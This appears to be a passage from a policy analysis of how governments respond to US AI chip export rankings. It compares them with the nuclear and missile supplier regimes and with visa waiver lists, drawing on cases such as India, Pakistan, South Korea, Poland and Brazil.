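*EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) reported that the rule could also cause Brazil material losses. It could affect private data centres that the federal government was encouraging through an incentive programme called Redata, as well as the government's own purchase of a supercomputer. Queiroz noted that American officials could still approve sales, so the rule was not a general embargo.

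Brazil's official reaction was restrained. A day after the announcement, President Lula's government was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Journalists emphasised Brazil's unusual place, which shows that the ranking was noticeable but doesn't show that the government resented it. If Brazil comes to resent the ranking, likely causes would be refused licences or an opposition politician making the list an issue, and neither would appear in the first few weeks.

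### How the Megaspeed case muddies the evidence

The South-East Asian governments may have been ready to help less because of the list than because of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that allegedly passed Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Ang puts the value of the chips at more than $7.5 billion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it emerged that American intelligence suspected a former Megaspeed executive of working for China. Beijing denies the espionage allegations.

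Much of the cooperation began long before the November rule. Singapore's police and customs opened an investigation into several companies in February 2025, and that June Singapore let BIS inspect Megaspeed's goods and documents on site. Indonesian officials who raided the company's local office in 2026 found server racks with their processors missing. If these governments continue investigating, they are completing work they had already begun, and the list may have made little difference to their cooperation.

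The scandal also gave these governments their own reasons to act. A government dislikes having a foreign company use its territory to deceive a major trading partner, especially when the deception is widely reported. Of the seven companies the United States blacklisted on 23 November, three were in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. These countries would probably have promised tighter checks that month even if Washington had not issued a list of countries.

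The case may also have made the list easier to accept. Wolf's theory ties resentment to a sense of injustice, and a government can hardly call an accusation unjust while its own police are investigating the company involved. Lawrence Wong did not deny that companies might be misusing Singapore as a trading hub, and said his government was looking for them. The 2025 tiers were different because the US government never told Poland what it had done wrong.

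The November rule is an easy test for the ranking government because the accusation was specific, the evidence was in the news, and a country that wanted to get off the list could guess what to do. Early compliance under those conditions is weak evidence of how countries would respond to a list whose criteria nobody can see. Brazil is the better country to watch, since none of the seven blacklisted companies was there.

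### Are countries buying or building alternatives?

Firm evidence that governments are hedging is thin. Most of what governments and their advisers have offered so far is plans, speeches and advice.

Anwar came closest to announcing a hedge between the United States and China. In an interview published on 24 November, he said that American curbs would not stop Malaysia from working with Beijing and Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026). He said he generally found China easier to deal with, and that foreign investors who wanted help protecting their supply chains would have to pay for it. But he also called it "fair" for Washington to bar American companies from exporting to China, and promised to observe that condition.

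Malaysia already had China as a second supplier and investor, and was keeping that relationship rather than seeking a new one because of an insult. Chinese investment is worth a lot to Malaysia, so its government would probably have said the same even if it cared nothing about rank. Anwar also had good reason to sound friendly, because he gave the interview before meeting President Xi Jinping in China that month.

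Anwar also argued that a common position among the members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, would strengthen each of them in talks with other countries. He discussed the rule with Lawrence Wong and hoped to raise it with Indonesia's president. A joint approach is closer to collective bargaining than to hedging, since the aim is better terms from the United States. It could still slow enforcement if Malaysia or Singapore withheld a concession until its neighbours agreed.

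The case for real alternatives comes mainly from researchers. Woodward and Rogoyski think that few countries could build leading models of their own, because the cost of training them grows two to three and a half times each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power for advanced AI. They suggest combining several cheaper protections:

- negotiated guarantees of access
- domestic control over the computers that run models, even if the models come from abroad
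- open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep
- computing power shared among countries in a region
- long-term investment in skilled people
- basic cyber security, because most successful attacks still exploit ordinary failings

Downloaded models are an attractive hedge against cut-offs because their developers can't switch them off. Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer Chinese open-source models. But the best ones come from China, so using them replaces dependence on the US with a looser tie to China. Woodward and Rogoyski think downloaded models are both more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

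How much a country would give up depends on what it wants to do. In the joint British and American assessment of July 2026, Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at exploiting software flaws but well behind the leading closed models. On 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so about twenty times. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get quite that performance.

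Defenders need many of the same skills to find flaws in their own systems. Those who switched to the open model in July would have had a noticeably weaker tool, while a ministry that wanted help drafting letters would have lost much less. A government could therefore reduce its reliance on American companies for everyday uses with little loss, but still depend on them for the most sensitive ones.

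### Rank, cost or unpredictability?

A government's requests are a clue to what bothers it. One bothered by its rank is likely to ask for the same treatment as its peers, one worried about supply is likely to ask for more chips or quicker licences, and one that fears sudden changes is likely to ask for notice, clear rules and guarantees. Poland mostly asked for the same treatment as France and Germany. In November 2026 Malaysia wanted clarification about licences, and Teo and Kessler spoke of a shared interest in consistent and clear rules.

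A country's rank is a poor explanation for why people there want alternatives to American models. Britain was in the top tier in January 2025, helped to found Pax Silica and was among the first countries to evaluate Mythos. Yet Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in Britain, argued for reducing dependence after an order that treated Britain no worse than any other foreign country. The request about the AI Security Institute then gave British officials another reason to agree with them, regardless of Britain's rank on any list.

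Economic cost explains more of the reaction, particularly in Malaysia, where ministers often talk about jobs and investment. It explains less of the reaction to the June order, because the models came back within weeks and the direct losses were probably small for most users. Critics were alarmed that access could be cut off again without notice, which is harder for a company to plan around than a high price or a fixed quota.

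Unpredictability therefore looks like the best explanation for the interest in hedging since 2025, though the evidence comes more from analysts than from government budgets. It also helps explain Poland's complaint that a new administration might change the tiers, which would have been a reasonable worry even for a country in the top tier.

Unpredictability and disrespect are hard to separate, however. Poland's digital ministry said that nobody had consulted it, allied users lost Fable 5 without warning, and Brazil's press got no explanation for the country's listing. Each of these made planning harder and could also make a government feel that Washington did not think it worth informing. A government can feel slighted in this way without ranking below any other, so the feeling is closer to Wolf's idea of disrespect than to Renshon's status deficits.

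## What do nuclear and missile supplier groups show?

The American tiers and lists are too new to show how a low rank affects a government over decades, but nuclear and missile exporters have sorted countries for about half a century. India resisted the exporters' rules for much of that time, then won an exception from them, and now wants to join the exporters.

### A treaty with two classes

Governments first signed the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* in July 1968. The text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Every other member counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

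The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them. The other members promise not to make or acquire any, and they accept safeguards (inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) on all their peaceful nuclear material. In exchange, every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and all members, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

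Good behaviour can't earn a country the treaty status of a nuclear-weapon state, because the cut-off date is fixed. Changing the date would take an amendment that all five nuclear-weapon states supported. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Under Rohan Mukherjee's theory this would be a closed order, yet nearly every country has joined the treaty and most have kept to it.

That counts against the idea that public ranking ruins cooperation, though the treaty was an easy case in one way, because most members had no plans to build a bomb. They gave up little by joining the lower category, and they gained some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build one either.

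### A group formed because of India

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used American heavy water. The next year, seven countries with nuclear technology founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), according to *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* by Carnegie Endowment analyst Mark Hibbs (2024).

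The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) now has 48 member states, which export sensitive technology and write common guidelines for selling it. Each state applies the guidelines through its own export licences. One set covers items made for nuclear use, and another covers dual-use items, which also have ordinary industrial uses. A buyer's government must promise, among other things, not to use the items in explosives and to let inspectors check.

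In 1992 the group added a stricter condition. Members would no longer sell specifically nuclear items to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it had IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The group counted India and Pakistan as non-nuclear-weapon states for this purpose. The condition named neither country, but both failed it because they wouldn't open their weapons programmes to inspectors.

A country outside the group can buy most nuclear goods if it meets the conditions, but members decide what those conditions are. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a new rule or a new member. In 2001 the members agreed on five factors to weigh when a country applies. Compliance with the NPT is one of them, but it isn't strictly a requirement. France was a founding member even though it had not yet joined the treaty.

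### "Nuclear apartheid"

India tested five more nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in an American journal (*Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh 1998). He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in India's hands if they made the five recognised powers safer. He pointed out that four nuclear powers together protected a group of countries stretching from Vancouver to Vladivostok, and that the United States also protected Japan, South Korea and Australasia. He wrote that only Africa and southern Asia were left out, and called this "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

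Singh objected in particular to the treaty's extension in 1995. He argued that India could have lived without an open arsenal as long as nobody had declared other countries' arsenals legitimate forever. His complaint fits what Larson and Shevchenko, Ward, and Mukherjee all expect, which is trouble when a government is blocked from raising its status.

But he spent at least as long on India's security. China had attacked India in 1962, tested its own bomb in 1964, and was helping Pakistan with nuclear and missile technology. "India's motive remains security", he wrote. He also denied that the tests were meant to win votes, arguing that a single small explosion would have been enough for that.

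Indian critics disagreed about the threat. Himal's *India doomsday clock* argued that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* found both motives: a new consensus among leaders that India needed the weapons, and a "widespread public thirst for international recognition".

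Rank alone probably didn't cause India's 1998 nuclear tests. Indian governments had disliked the Non-Proliferation Treaty for thirty years without openly building an arsenal, and by 1998 other things had changed, including the party in power and the evidence of Chinese help to Pakistan. But resentment of the ranking seems to have made the decision to test easier to defend at home.

India cooperated poorly with the exporters throughout this period. It refused to sign the NPT or the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, and it bought nuclear goods in defiance of the NSG's guidelines. *Eyes on the Prize* (Hibbs, 2018) reports that India condemned export controls as neo-colonialist and even racist. But its defiance had limits, and the exporters later credited it with not sharing technology such as enrichment, which Pakistan's chief nuclear buyer passed to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

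### The exception for one country

Singh also wrote that being a nuclear-weapon state was not "a status for others to grant". India nevertheless spent the next decade seeking something close to that status from the exporters. On 6 September 2008, under heavy American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) agreed by consensus to open civilian nuclear trade with India (NSG, *NSG Public Statement*, 2008). China, a member, did not block the decision.

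The waiver is written for India by name. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India had done or promised:

- separating its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and opening the civilian ones to inspectors
- setting up an effective export control system and matching its control lists to the group's
- not passing enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries without it
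- continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests
- being ready to help negotiate a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons

In return, members could sell reactors, fuel and dual-use goods to the plants under inspection. India kept its weapons and did not have to sign the NPT.

Cooperation rose, as measured by export controls. After fighting the rules for three decades, India's government copied them into its own system, as Larson and Shevchenko would expect once a club begins to look open. But the material reward was also large, and India's foreign minister pointed to energy when he welcomed the decision that day as a landmark in the "quest for energy security" (Pranab Mukherjee, 2008). India's policy had also begun to shift before anyone offered it an exemption. Sood's *India and non-proliferation export control regimes* traces the change to the 1990s, when India was opening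 its economy and people were growing more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. The US government, meanwhile, wanted a counterweight to China.

Some supporters of the ranking criticised the exemption. Goldschmidt (2011), in *NSG Membership*, argued that it undermined the credibility of the whole non-proliferation regime, and proposed general criteria for any country outside the NPT. The women's peace organisation WILPF complained that the United States had used "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that opposed the deal. Promoting one country can therefore annoy others that had accepted and followed the old rules.

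### Words for Brazil, and a rule that upset India

In June 2011 the NSG tightened its rules on exporting the most sensitive nuclear technologies, enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce material for a power station or a bomb. President George W. Bush had first asked the group to stop the spread of both technologies to new countries, but nearly all the other members refused. The group instead negotiated criteria that a buyer would have to meet (Hibbs, 2011, *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*).

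An early draft was a problem for Brazil and Argentina because it required buyers to have an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, and neither country had signed one. Brazil's defence ministry opposed signing, and Argentina held back out of consideration for Brazil. The two countries inspect each other through a joint agency called ABACC, so the 2008 draft accepted that kind of regional arrangement instead. Some other members and IAEA officials objected that ABACC was no substitute, because the protocol helps inspectors find undeclared plants.

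South Africa disliked the requirement for a different reason. Signing the protocol is voluntary, and South Africa thought it shouldn't become a condition of trade. Pretorius (2013) complains that American commentators reported this objection without really trying to explain it.

Under the final wording, as reproduced by EDAM (2012), a Turkish think tank, suppliers should sell only to a country that has the protocol in force or, "pending this", has suitable safeguards "including a regional accounting and control arrangement". "Pending this" implies that Brazil will sign one day, but it sets no deadline. Brazil's government could therefore tell its generals that the country was exempt, and the protocol's supporters could say that the protocol remained the standard.

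The wording gave Brazil very little in practice, since Hibbs thought it unlikely that anyone would sell Brazil or Argentina the technology anyway. It mainly spared them from belonging to a group whose rules classed them as unfit. Brazil continued to cooperate, accepting the new criteria and agreeing to keep discussing whether the protocol should become a condition for all nuclear exports.

Turkey objected to language telling suppliers to consider a region's "general conditions of stability and security" and whether a buyer had a believable reason to want the technology. It dropped its objection after the group deleted those phrases, but the final text still lets suppliers take "any relevant factors" into account. Hibbs judges that the change had no effect in substance. If so, Turkey was objecting largely to the insult, although it may also have thought that suppliers would find vague discretion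 harder to use against it than a written test.

India, unlike Brazil and Turkey, did not take part in the negotiations. The new criteria required buyers to belong to the NPT, which ruled India out. Indian newspapers accused the group of breaking its 2008 promise, and in August the foreign minister, S.M. Krishna, told parliament that India expected members to honour the "clean waiver" and engage in "full" nuclear cooperation (domain-b's *India expects NSG members to abide by 2008 clean waiver*, 2011).

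Hibbs thinks the accusation was mistaken. The waiver had said that sensitive exports would stay subject to the group's separate rules, and India knew that members were planning to tighten them. India would also have failed several of the other criteria. Russia had long been reluctant to export this technology, and American and French officials had said before the new rules that they would not supply it to India.

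India's foreign minister protested against a rule that took away almost nothing India was about to receive. This is one of the better pieces of evidence that a low rank can offend a government by itself, though it is imperfect because India did want the technology. France later refused an Indian request for enrichment items because of the rule. India continued to cooperate after its protest.

### What India would gain by joining

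India and Pakistan both applied to join the NSG in 2016. By then the waiver had already given India most of what a nuclear buyer needs.

| | From 1992 to 2008 | After the waiver | As a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors and fuel for inspected plants | Barred, with some disputed exceptions | Allowed | Allowed |
| Enrichment and reprocessing technology | Barred | Restricted, then barred from 2011 | Still barred, unless all members agree to a change |
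| Say over the group's rules | None | The chair consults India | A veto over changes |
| Say over Pakistan's entry | None | None | A veto |

Indian officials said that outsiders depend on the whims of suppliers. Hibbs considers the risk of India losing its waiver minimal, because the group could withdraw it only by consensus. Some officials also claimed that India needed membership to meet its climate targets, which he calls "hardly credible". The main obstacle to new foreign reactors in India has been its law on who pays after an accident. South Asian Voices' *Why India Doesn't Need the NSG and Why It Does* likewise concluded, just after the bid failed, that India's nuclear programme didn't really require membership.

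Later events support this. India was still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group when Australia agreed to sell it uranium in July 2026 (Dutta, 2026, in *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*), and when it announced plans a month later to open its nuclear industry to private and foreign investors (The Express Tribune, 2026, in *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology*).

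That leaves status as a large part of the explanation for India's bid, and Hibbs suggests it may be the most important reason. Membership would mark India as a country that makes the rules on strategic technology. It would also be the closest India could get to recognition as a nuclear power, since nobody expects an amendment to the NPT.

The vetoes in the table are real advantages too, particularly the one over Pakistan. Domestic politics also mattered, because the Congress party had won the waiver in 2008 and membership would let Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party outdo it. Standing was probably the biggest motive, but India does not seem to have put it ahead of everything else. Hibbs reports that India's interest in joining soon had receded by the late 2010s, and that in 2024 members felt no pressure from India to decide.

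India's bid failed at a meeting in Seoul in June 2016. By some accounts, China was the only member to block it. China insisted that any route for India also be open to Pakistan, its ally. Rafael Grossi, who had chaired the group, tried to draft criteria that could apply to every applicant, but one government objected to the procedure and others thought the draft favoured India. India is still gathering support. During a state visit to Slovakia in June 2026, it obtained a promise of a "constructive approach" from its hosts, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach*.

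India continued to cooperate formally after its rejection. Between 2016 and 2018 it joined the three other main export control groups, which cover missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological weapons. It is less certain how well India cooperates inside them. An official from an NSG government told Hibbs that "India has been difficult" there, but couldn't give details because of confidentiality rules.

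### Pakistan's veto in Geneva

Pakistan was in much the same legal position as India in 2008, but the waiver covered only India. Pakistani diplomats have complained about this ever since, and they could act on the complaint at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 65 members decide by consensus. Pakistan used that rule to block negotiations on a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons.

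In January 2011 Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, linked the two matters, protesting that the "discriminatory waiver" would help India stockpile bomb-making material (Rediff, 2011). Pakistan had not softened its position five years later. In *Statement by Special Assistant to the Prime Minister on Foreign Affairs*, Fatemi (2016) said the discriminatory policies of nuclear suppliers left it "no room for flexibility or compromise".

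This looks like a textbook case of issue linkage, in which a government resented an exception made for its rival and withheld cooperation in another forum, but Pakistan also had a strong security reason to withhold it. IPFM's *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014), from a group of independent experts on nuclear materials, estimated that India had about 0.57 tons of plutonium for weapons and Pakistan about 0.17. India had another 5 tons or so from power reactors that inspectors did not cover. A ban on new production would have prevented Pakistan from catching up.

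The waiver could make the gap worse, because a country that can import uranium for its power stations can save its own for bombs. So when Pakistani diplomats say "discriminatory", they are partly describing a material loss.

The dates don't establish whether the waiver caused Pakistan's opposition to the talks. The talks had an agreed mandate from 1995 but still hadn't started by the time of the waiver. In 2009, a year after the waiver, the conference adopted a programme of work centred on the ban. Pakistan could have vetoed the programme but didn't, and hardened its opposition only afterwards. At the UN in 2025, Pakistan explained its opposition entirely by the size of existing stockpiles and didn't mention the waiver. It did complain about the waiver in a separate, undated statement to the UN, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan (APP's *Non-proliferation regime undermined by discriminatory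 waivers amid growing nuclear dangers*). Security concerns alone would probably have kept Pakistan out of the talks, but the waiver gave it another reason and a better argument for staying out.

Pakistan did not turn against export controls in general. It had embraced them after 2004, when it confirmed the smuggling to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2016 it invited diplomats from NSG countries to a briefing on why it deserved to join, where a Foreign Office official asked for objective criteria that would apply to every country outside the NPT (Dawn). Another Pakistani official wanted the group to consider both applications at the same time (APP). Pakistan could wait because China kept selling it nuclear power plants despite many members' objections. China argued that the contracts predated the 1992 rule.

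### South Korea looks at Japan

The NPT puts South Korea and Japan in the same class, but their separate agreements with the United States treat them differently. These agreements give the United States some control over what each country does with nuclear material and technology of American origin. Japan obtained long-term advance consent to reprocess used fuel in an agreement that took effect in 1988. South Korea asked for similar consent while negotiating its 2015 agreement, and the United States refused (Kim, 2026, in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*).

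South Korea says it wants a change because it runs 26 commercial reactors and imports all their fuel. Its newspapers also talk about fairness, particularly since July 2026, when the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that might eventually allow enrichment there. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) pointed out that South Korea joined the NPT 13 years before Saudi Arabia and has an Additional Protocol, which Saudi Arabia lacks. It asked for recognition of Korea's "maturity as a responsible nuclear power" and for authority like Japan's.

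The Saudi agreement took nothing from South Korea, and President Trump threw it into doubt a day later by making it conditional on Saudi recognition of Israel. The editorial's anger is what status theories would predict when a country with a weaker claim seems about to overtake one with a stronger claim. But an editorial isn't a government's position, and editors have an incentive to sound indignant.

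The United States has security reasons for treating the two neighbours differently. In 1992 the two Koreas agreed that neither would have enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea broke that promise, but a South Korean plant would make the agreement harder to revive. Some South Koreans also want their country to have its own nuclear weapons, an idea President Lee Jae Myung has rejected. Eliot Kang, a former US non-proliferation official, warned in June 2026 that talk of South Korean nuclear weapons could complicate negotiations (Lee, 2026, in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

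In November 2025 the two governments published a joint fact sheet that promised a path towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing, alongside American support for nuclear-powered submarines and $350 billion of Korean investment. Formal talks opened on 2 June 2026 (Park, 2026, in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). They then stalled, and South Korea's National Security Office acknowledged that delays in the investment projects had held them up (Ji, 2026, in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*). Issues were linked here too, but the linkage appears to have worked against the lower-ranked country.

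South Korea has protested but kept cooperating. Its companies work on American reactor projects, and in October 2026 a US official in Seoul called their part in expanding nuclear power "almost mandatory" (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). The country depends on American protection against North Korea, so it would have had good reason to cooperate even if it deeply resented the slight.

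### Missiles: categories of equipment, classes of owner

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven industrial democracies announced in 1987, sorts equipment rather than countries into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more, along with their main subsystems and the plants that make them. Category II covers less capable systems, as well as parts and materials that often have civilian uses. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting anything in Category I, whoever the buyer is, and judge Category II exports case by case.

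The ranking comes from membership, and from letting some members keep long-range missiles that others had to give up. From 1993 the United States asked most new members of the missile group to renounce offensive missiles of Category I size. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had abandoned such programmes by the time they joined. India joined on 27 June 2016, three days after the nuclear group's meeting in Seoul ended, and kept its nuclear-armed missiles.

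India hoped that joining the missile group would make its application to the nuclear group more credible, according to Hibbs. Soon after joining, it agreed with Russia to jointly produce an advanced long-range cruise missile, which annoyed Western members that had backed its entry. India did cooperate more by accepting the group's export rules, but membership didn't make it share the other members' wish for fewer missiles. Its rivalry with China and Pakistan is enough to explain why.

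China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004. The members did not agree to admit it, mainly because they doubted its control over its own missile exporters. China had promised since the early 1990s to respect the regime's guidelines, and it didn't renounce that promise after the rejection. The United States sanctioned Chinese firms for missile sales both before and after 2004, so it is hard to see a clear fall in cooperation. Chinese sales to Pakistan, which Singh complained about in 1998, had obvious commercial and strategic motives that predate any slight.

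Hibbs attributes China's later veto of India in the NSG to Beijing's rivalry with India and support for Pakistan. This is more plausible than revenge for the rejection of China's application to the missile group, since India had no vote on that application.

South Korea accepted a separate limit in 1979, when it promised the United States not to build ballistic missiles with a range above 180 kilometres. The two governments raised the limit to 300 kilometres in 2001, the year South Korea joined the MTCR, and to 800 in 2012. They removed the cap on warhead weight in 2017 and ended the restrictions entirely on 21 May 2021. South Korean politicians celebrated the recovery of their "missile sovereignty", a phrase about national status. But most of the earlier changes had followed advances in North Korea's missiles, which gave both allies a military reason to loosen the rules. South Korea stayed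 closely allied with the United States for all 42 years, and it saw its limit rise during that time.

### How AI chips differ

The most obvious difference between the NPT and the AI tiers of January 2025 is consent. NPT members chose to join, received promises in return and may withdraw on three months' notice, whereas nobody outside the United States signed the tiers. The tiers were more like the NSG's rules for India and Pakistan before 2008, when a group of sellers set conditions for buyers who had no vote. India and Pakistan also cooperated least, but the lack of a vote may not have been the reason, because unlike other buyers they had hostile neighbors and nuclear weapons to protect.

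AI technology also changes much faster than nuclear technology. Enrichment and reprocessing date from the Second World War, so a restriction from 1978 still covered most of the important technology thirty years later. A cap on AI chips can become too tight or irrelevant within two or three years as chips and models improve. Officials therefore have to revise AI rules often, which gives a low-ranked country frequent chances to move up, but also frequent occasions to be disappointed, and makes it harder to plan.

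Another difference is that more governments want AI. Few countries ever planned an enrichment plant, and those that did could usually buy fuel abroad instead. Nearly every government now wants AI for its companies and public services, so a low AI tier affects more countries, and it affects their ordinary economic life. The security case for a low tier is also harder to explain. A minister in Lisbon can easily see why exporters guard plutonium, but may not see why they should be as cautious about a data centre that serves hospitals and banks.

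The Nuclear Suppliers Group can admit a new member only if all 48 current members agree, and India has been waiting ten years for admission. The US government can change a country's AI tier quickly and on its own. That should make promotion a more believable reward, but also a less secure one, because the US can reverse it without other countries' agreement.

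## What do visa waiver lists and export whitelists show?

Visa lists and export whitelists are as public as the AI tiers were and have existed for much longer, which makes it possible to compare governments left off a list with governments removed from one. If the research on loss of standing is right, the governments that were removed should mind more. The United States did not add Poland to its list of countries for visa-free travel until 2019. It added Romania in January 2025 but removed it that May, before the new status had come into force.

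### A list with a numerical test

Citizens of countries in the US Visa Waiver Program can visit for up to 90 days, for tourism or business, without a visa. They fill in an online form, and a computer system checks them against police and security databases before they can board a plane, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Waiver Program*. Britain was the first member, in 1988, and Romania would have been the 43rd.

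Everyone else has to attend an interview at a consulate and pay a fee, which was $160 for most of the 2010s and is not refunded if an officer turns them down. Travellers find this a nuisance, and some find it insulting, but it does fairly little harm to their country as a whole.

The best-known condition for joining the Visa Waiver Program is that American officials refused fewer than 3% of a country's applications for visitor visas in a year, according to the National Law Review. The country's government must also take back citizens whom the United States deports. The Niskanen Center's *Romania was removed from the Visa Waiver Program* notes that a country can also qualify on its average refusal rate over two years.

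American law requires consular officers to assume that visa applicants intend to stay permanently until they show otherwise. The refusal rate therefore depends on who applies and how officers judge them, and a foreign government controls neither. Still, the test is public and the same for everyone, and the January 2025 chip rule offered no such test.

A 2007 law let the Secretary of Homeland Security admit countries with refusal rates of up to 10% if they met extra security conditions. The Congressional Research Service reports that this power lapsed in July 2009 because the department had not finished a system for recording departures with fingerprints or other biometric data.

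### Poland waits

Poland stopped requiring visas for Americans in 1991, but the United States kept requiring them for Poles. Polish complaints about this grew sharper in 2003, when Poland was one of very few countries to send troops to the invasion of Iraq. Poland then led a multinational division there, with about 2,500 soldiers of its own, and later sent a similar number to Afghanistan. More than sixty Poles died in the two wars.

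Polish President Aleksander Kwaśniewski raised Poland's exclusion from the US visa waiver program with President George W. Bush at the White House in January 2004. In December 2010, President Barack Obama told a later Polish president that he expected to solve the problem while he was in office. Obama supported a bill that would have changed the test for joining the program, but Poland was still excluded when he left office.

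In November 2008, the United States used its flexible rule to admit the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and South Korea, but not Poland. This was probably harder for Poland to accept than the waiting. It had sent more soldiers to Iraq than any of those six European countries, but its refusal rate that year was nearly 14%, too high to qualify. The rate fell just below 10% in 2010, a year after the flexible rule had ended.

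Poland had about as good a reason for status resentment as an ally can have, but its largest decisions don't show much damage to cooperation with the United States. It bought 48 American F-16 fighters in 2003, agreed to host American missile interceptors in 2008, and ordered Patriot air defence missiles in 2018.

Poland became a harder bargainer in those years. Donald Tusk's government brought the troops home from Iraq in October 2008, as it had promised voters. It held out for air defences in the talks about interceptors, and in 2011 it stayed out of the bombing of Libya. But countries in the visa waiver programme made similar choices. Spain and Italy left Iraq before Poland did, and Germany also stayed out of the bombing of Libya. The war's unpopularity is a simpler explanation than visas for Poland's withdrawal from Iraq, and its worry about Russia explains its interest in air defences.

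Some Polish officials were disillusioned. In a private conversation that a Polish magazine published in 2014, Sikorski, then foreign minister, called the American alliance worthless and even harmful because it gave Poles a false sense of security. He was talking about defence, not visas, and his government kept asking for more American troops.

Poland joined the US Visa Waiver Program because its visa refusal rate fell. Once the country was in the EU, Poles who wanted to work abroad could go to Britain or Ireland legally, so fewer had a reason to overstay a US visa. US consular officers refused about 25% of Polish applicants in 2007, 4% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2019. Visa-free travel began on 11 November 2019, Poland's Independence Day.

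The visa waiver test gave no weight to loyalty, which is exactly what Poles complained about. But it also let their ministers blame something other than American contempt, and for most of the 2010s they could see Poland's visa refusal rate getting closer to the 3% threshold. When a list has no criteria, a country's ministers have no such explanation to offer and no way to track their progress.

### The EU asks for equal treatment

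The EU has a single list of countries whose citizens can enter its members without a visa. Americans could therefore visit both France and Bulgaria without one, while the United States required visas from Bulgarians but not from the French. Under EU law, a member in Bulgaria's position can notify the European Commission. If the foreign country has not dropped its visa requirement within two years, the Commission is supposed to suspend visa-free travel for that country's citizens.

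Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Poland and Romania used the procedure against the United States in 2014. The two years ran out in April 2016, and the Commission did nothing. In March 2017 the European Parliament voted to demand action within two months. The Commission chose to keep negotiating, arguing that requiring visas for Americans would hurt European tourism and trade and might provoke Washington to retaliate.

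The Parliament eventually sued, but in September 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had discretion and did not have to suspend anything. By then Poland and Croatia had joined the American programme separately, by meeting the 3% test.

Most members were willing to protest on behalf of five countries but not to support suspension, which would have meant giving up American visitors or risking their own citizens' visa-free travel. The Commission's protest in January 2025, on behalf of the 17 members in the middle chip tier, also asked for equal treatment. The visa dispute suggests that retaliation would have been unlikely even if the tiers had lasted.

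### Canada wants a trade agreement

Governments that felt wronged over Canadian visas did link issues, and they got what they wanted.

Canada dropped its visa requirement for Czechs in the autumn of 2007 and restored it in July 2009, after nearly 3,000 Czech citizens, many of them Roma, had asked for asylum. The Czech Republic was therefore demoted, as well as facing a long exclusion. The Czech government recalled its ambassador for consultations and started requiring visas from Canadian diplomats. It could not require them from ordinary Canadians because the EU decides that for all its members.

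Canada and the EU were negotiating a large trade agreement, CETA, at the time. Czech politicians warned that their country might not ratify it while the visa requirement remained. Canada and the EU announced in October 2013 that they had agreed on the main terms, and Canada dropped the requirement in November. Another reason was that Canada had tightened its asylum rules the year before and expected fewer claims.

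Romania and Bulgaria had never been on Canada's visa-free list. In 2016, when the EU-Canada trade agreement was ready to sign, both refused to approve it unless Canada promised to lift its visa requirement. In October, Canada promised visa-free travel for some of their citizens from May 2017 and for all of them from December 2017. They dropped their objections, and the EU and Canada signed the agreement on 30 October.

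The same two countries had a similar grievance against the United States but got much less from Washington. Canada wanted something that every EU member had to approve, while the United States was asking for nothing comparable that Bulgaria could block. How much a government resents its rank may matter less than whether it can veto something the other country wants.

It is also doubtful that resentment drove the vetoes. Romania and Bulgaria made a specific demand and stopped when Canada agreed to it, whereas a government that wanted to punish Canada would have made the process long and unpleasant. Their argument was partly about equal treatment with other EU members, but visa-free travel was worth having anyway, so the case fits ordinary bargaining as well as it fits wounded pride.

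### Japan removes South Korea from its whitelist

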